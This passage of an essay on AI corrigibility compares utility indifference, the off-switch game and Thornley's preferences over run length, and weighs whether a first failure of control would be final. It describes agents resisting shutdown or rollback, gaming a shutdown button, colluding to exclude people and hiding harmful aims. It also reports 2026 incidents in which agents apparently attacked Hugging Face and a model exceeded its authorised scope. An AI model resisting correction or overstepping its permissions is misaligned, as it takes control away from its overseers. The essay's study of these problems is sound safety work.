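3. It repairs the restore mechanism if that breaks, or at least reports the damage.
4. It keeps the restore possible as it changes itself, and builds only helpers that are corrigible too.

A designer could try penalizing the agent for deception or for blocking a restore. Soares and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory because the agent would still benefit from finding a form of interference the penalty doesn't cover. They consider it dangerous to run code that searches for one, even if the search is likely to fail, and they want designs that never create the incentive to interfere. This is a good aim, but an operator should still keep the saved versions where the agent can't write to them. That barrier also stops accidents and may well hold against an agent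 of modest ability.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the argument needs stronger premises than its supporters usually state. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying in operation can help with one goal and conflict with the rest, so the conclusion depends on what the goals are and how much each counts. He adds that a global catastrophe would badly hinder many goals an agent might have. A mathematical version of the argument, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns what agents would do under most rearrangements of their values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this reveals little about how an agent with a particular set of values will behave.

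These objections seem right that the argument shows only that a single-minded agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist, not that training produces such agents. In experiments, some leading models have sometimes resisted shutdown, although clearer instructions greatly reduce this. Thorstad points out that this evidence does not extend to situations where catastrophe is at stake.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

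Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) starts with an AI whose operators are ready to blow it up if it turns against them. This threat does not make the AI behave, since it can instead try to take control of the explosives or of the person holding the detonator. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether its operators set off the explosives.

A fixed reward for stopping doesn't achieve this. Suppose an agent expects to score 100 if it keeps running and receives 40 for shutting down when someone presses a button. A trick that lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 10% is then worth

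0.4 × (100 − 40) = 24 points,

and the agent will use it if it costs less. If the designers raise the reward to 150, a trick that raises the chance of a press from 50% to 90% is worth 20 points, so now the agent has a reason to get itself shut down. It might do something alarming on purpose. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change.

The reward therefore has to adjust itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, N is the agent's normal score and S is a score for shutting down properly. The agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f if someone does, where

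f = E[N | no press] − E[S | press],

and both averages depend on what the agent has done beforehand. Whatever it does, it now expects the same total in either case, so no trick that merely changes the chance of a press is worth even the smallest cost. Once someone has pressed the button, f is fixed. The agent can then only improve S, which it does by shutting down.

This solves the original problem but creates others. Suppose the agent writes control software for cranes, and making them obey the stop command would lower its score by one point. If it leaves this out and someone presses the button, S falls by 1,000, but f rises by 1,000 to compensate, so the agent scores one point higher by leaving it out. In the same way, an agent that trains helpers would not give up any points to make them restorable.

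It may also try to "manage the news". Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. It could build an arm that presses the agent's button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and the compensation raises the score on tails to 10 as well. The arm doubles the expected score without changing the coin. The agent also has a reason to remove anything that presses the button after good news. For a trading agent, that could include an alarm that triggers a rollback when profits look suspiciously high.

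Soares and colleagues think that reasoning differently about hypothetical cases might fix the second problem. The crane problem seems harder to them because compensation is the core of the method. They say Armstrong's version avoids it but leaves the agent acting on false beliefs and so taking bad gambles. Designers would also have to define a proper shutdown. An agent halfway through a construction project could endanger people by letting go of the cranes at once, but if it is allowed to finish dismantling the building first, it could keep running for days.

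### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) does not rely on compensation. Its robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is, so the person's decision to switch the robot off is useful information about that utility. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its three choices are worth:

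- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a person who knows which case applies: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the person will stop the action exactly when it is harmful. More generally, if π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action of value U, the gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that aims to do what a person wants. They prove that if the person always decides correctly whether to switch it off, the robot never expects to do worse by leaving that decision to the person, and it expects to do better whenever it thinks its action could be either good or bad.

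A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it acts or defers, and any chance that the person will decide wrongly makes acting at once better. The next table keeps the values +10 and −20 but varies the robot's confidence. The last column assumes the person errs equally often in both cases.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Human error rate above which deferring stops being best |
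|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot should not always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. An overconfident agent, though, could treat its operators the same way. Programming the agent to be permanently unsure would avoid this but make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

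Later work has relaxed the assumptions about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person's rationality is limited, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for the robot to defer in that setting, but it does not guarantee that the robot will.

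Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that their robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper objection a year earlier. Uncertainty makes an agent accept correction only about the things it is uncertain of, and an agent can be uncertain about what satisfies people while being certain that satisfaction, as its designers defined it, is what counts. It might then study which drugs satisfy people most, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

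The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person. An operator can't assume this when they suspect that a fault has changed the agent's goal, which is when a rollback matters most.

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proposes changing what the agent has preferences about. He starts from a theorem that Thorstad sets out in detail. The theorem concerns an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably cause a press if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

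Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. This fairly describes how a well-trained assistant should behave, but it leaves open whether the agent would try to prevent the request.

Thornley's own answer is an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose a delivery robot could stop at noon after 3 or 5 deliveries, or in the evening after 20. It prefers 5 by noon to 3 by noon, but has no preference between 5 by noon and 20 by evening. This differs from indifference because an indifferent robot would choose the evening run if someone added one more delivery to it, whereas Thornley's would still have no preference. No such bonus would give it a reason to use resources to change its stopping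 time.

To train for this, Thornley and colleagues reduce an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent should learn to pick the length at random and do as well as possible in a run of that length. They have tested this in small simulated worlds, with agents far simpler than a general-purpose model.

According to Thorstad, solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. For example, a delivery robot that won't give up anything to keep running longer might not stop to charge its battery. Designers would have to make it try to prevent ordinary interruptions, such as a dead battery, but not those its operators choose.

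Rollback raises a further difficulty because the restored version keeps running afterwards. If the robot counts its replacement as the end of its own run, Thornley's method might carry over. But if it also counts deliveries made by the restored version, it is choosing between runs of the same length, and it can prefer to prevent the rollback.

Dung and Mai suggest keeping the training method in reserve, so that developers could switch to it if resistance to shutdown became a major problem. Switching would take far longer than deploying a spare model, because developers would first have to train a new model.

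### Whether the first serious failure would be final

All these proposals are still research, so it matters whether developers will have time to learn from failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think they won't. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), they argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Adler's review of the book describes their comparison with space probes, which engineers can test only in approximate conditions before the real landing.

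Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of the Viking 1 lander. It had worked on Mars for six years when NASA sent it a software update in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. NASA could repair the lander through updates only as long as no fault affected the antenna.

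Testing has a similar limit. NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause is that fuel and oxidizer leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests in a vacuum chamber on Earth could not have reproduced that journey. Yudkowsky also cites Chernobyl, where a reactor with a flawed design ran for years before it exploded during a safety test.

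Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goal could stop people from correcting it, and could kill them.
2. People can survive testing only AIs that cannot yet do this.
3. Such tests differ from the real case in a way that matters, because an AI that reasons well will also know that it can't succeed yet. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.
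4. The first AI that could succeed therefore has to be safe without any chance of a second attempt.

The main reply is that people can still learn a great deal from failures before that point. The discussion below *Irretrievability* collects several statements of this view, all responding to earlier versions of the argument. Paul Christiano, who proposed the voting committees described earlier, expects trial and error to reveal a lot about what works. Sam Marks suggests that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith points out that developers might catch an AI attempting to take over and learn from the attempt.

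Yudkowsky argues that people can learn from weaker systems but may not learn enough, as NASA had learned from earlier probes and still lost this one. Another participant concludes that the disagreement is about how far lessons carry over, and that historical comparisons can't settle that question. This seems right, since the comparisons show that a project can fail despite careful preparation, but space probes have also succeeded.

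Opponents also argue that capability grows in small steps, which leaves time to react. This works only if people can detect and correct a fault before the next step. One participant describes the problem as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast people can correct it. If a new generation of models arrives every four months and a fault takes six months to detect, the developer will have trained the next generation before anyone knows about the fault. Dung and Mai also warn that a sudden jump in capability could defeat several safeguards at once.

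A third reply is that many AIs could keep one another in check, with the rest opposing any single rogue. Yudkowsky answers that very capable AIs could make a deal among themselves that leaves people out. He adds that there would still be no second try if the arrangement failed. It also shares the weaknesses of Byzantine agreement, since it needs enough AIs with sound aims. This looks like the weakest of the replies, at least while developers train their models on much the same data by similar methods.

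Lawfare, reviewing the book, identifies three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. For someone who plans to rely on rollback, the disagreement comes down to these premises:

| Premise in dispute | Those who expect the first failure to be final | Their opponents |
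|---|---|---|
| What a misaligned AI does while it is still weak | It behaves well until resistance can succeed | It makes clumsy attempts that people notice |
| Whether corrections found on weak AIs work on strong ones | Too unreliably to stake everyone's life on | Often enough, if people keep testing as capability grows |
| Whether people can act in time | One failure is enough to end their control | They can stop, restore and try again between steps |
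| Whether several AIs are independent checks | They may share aims or make a deal | Some would expose or stop a rogue |

If the left-hand answers are correct, nobody will be able to load a saved version when it is most needed. If the right-hand answers are correct, rollback is one of the main ways to get through the intermediate steps safely.

The incidents of 2026 fit both views. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. Yudkowsky wrote his essay before the intrusion, but his argument implies that recovery was possible only because the agents could not prevent it, and that a successful recovery from weak agents is no evidence that recovery from strong ones would work. It also implies that developers who pause are admitting that they lack a solution.

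His opponents can point out that OpenAI's agents misbehaved before they were able to prevent correction. OpenAI could still stop them, and investigators could read their messages. Some engineers propose using such failures to improve training. A developer would return to a checkpoint from before the bad behaviour, change the training, test the result under strong pressure to cheat, and repeat until the behaviour no longer appeared. The plan is for models that are already mostly sound. Its proponents accept that testing a model that hides a harmful aim is a much harder security problem.

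OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also supports both readings. In internal tests, OpenAI caught the model exceeding its authorised scope before any customer could use it. But this was two months after the intrusion, and whatever OpenAI had learned from the intrusion did not keep the problem out of its next model. Following one correction through several generations of models would provide better evidence. If the correction keeps working as the models become more capable, without engineers having to rediscover it each time, the case for learning by trial and error becomes considerably stronger.
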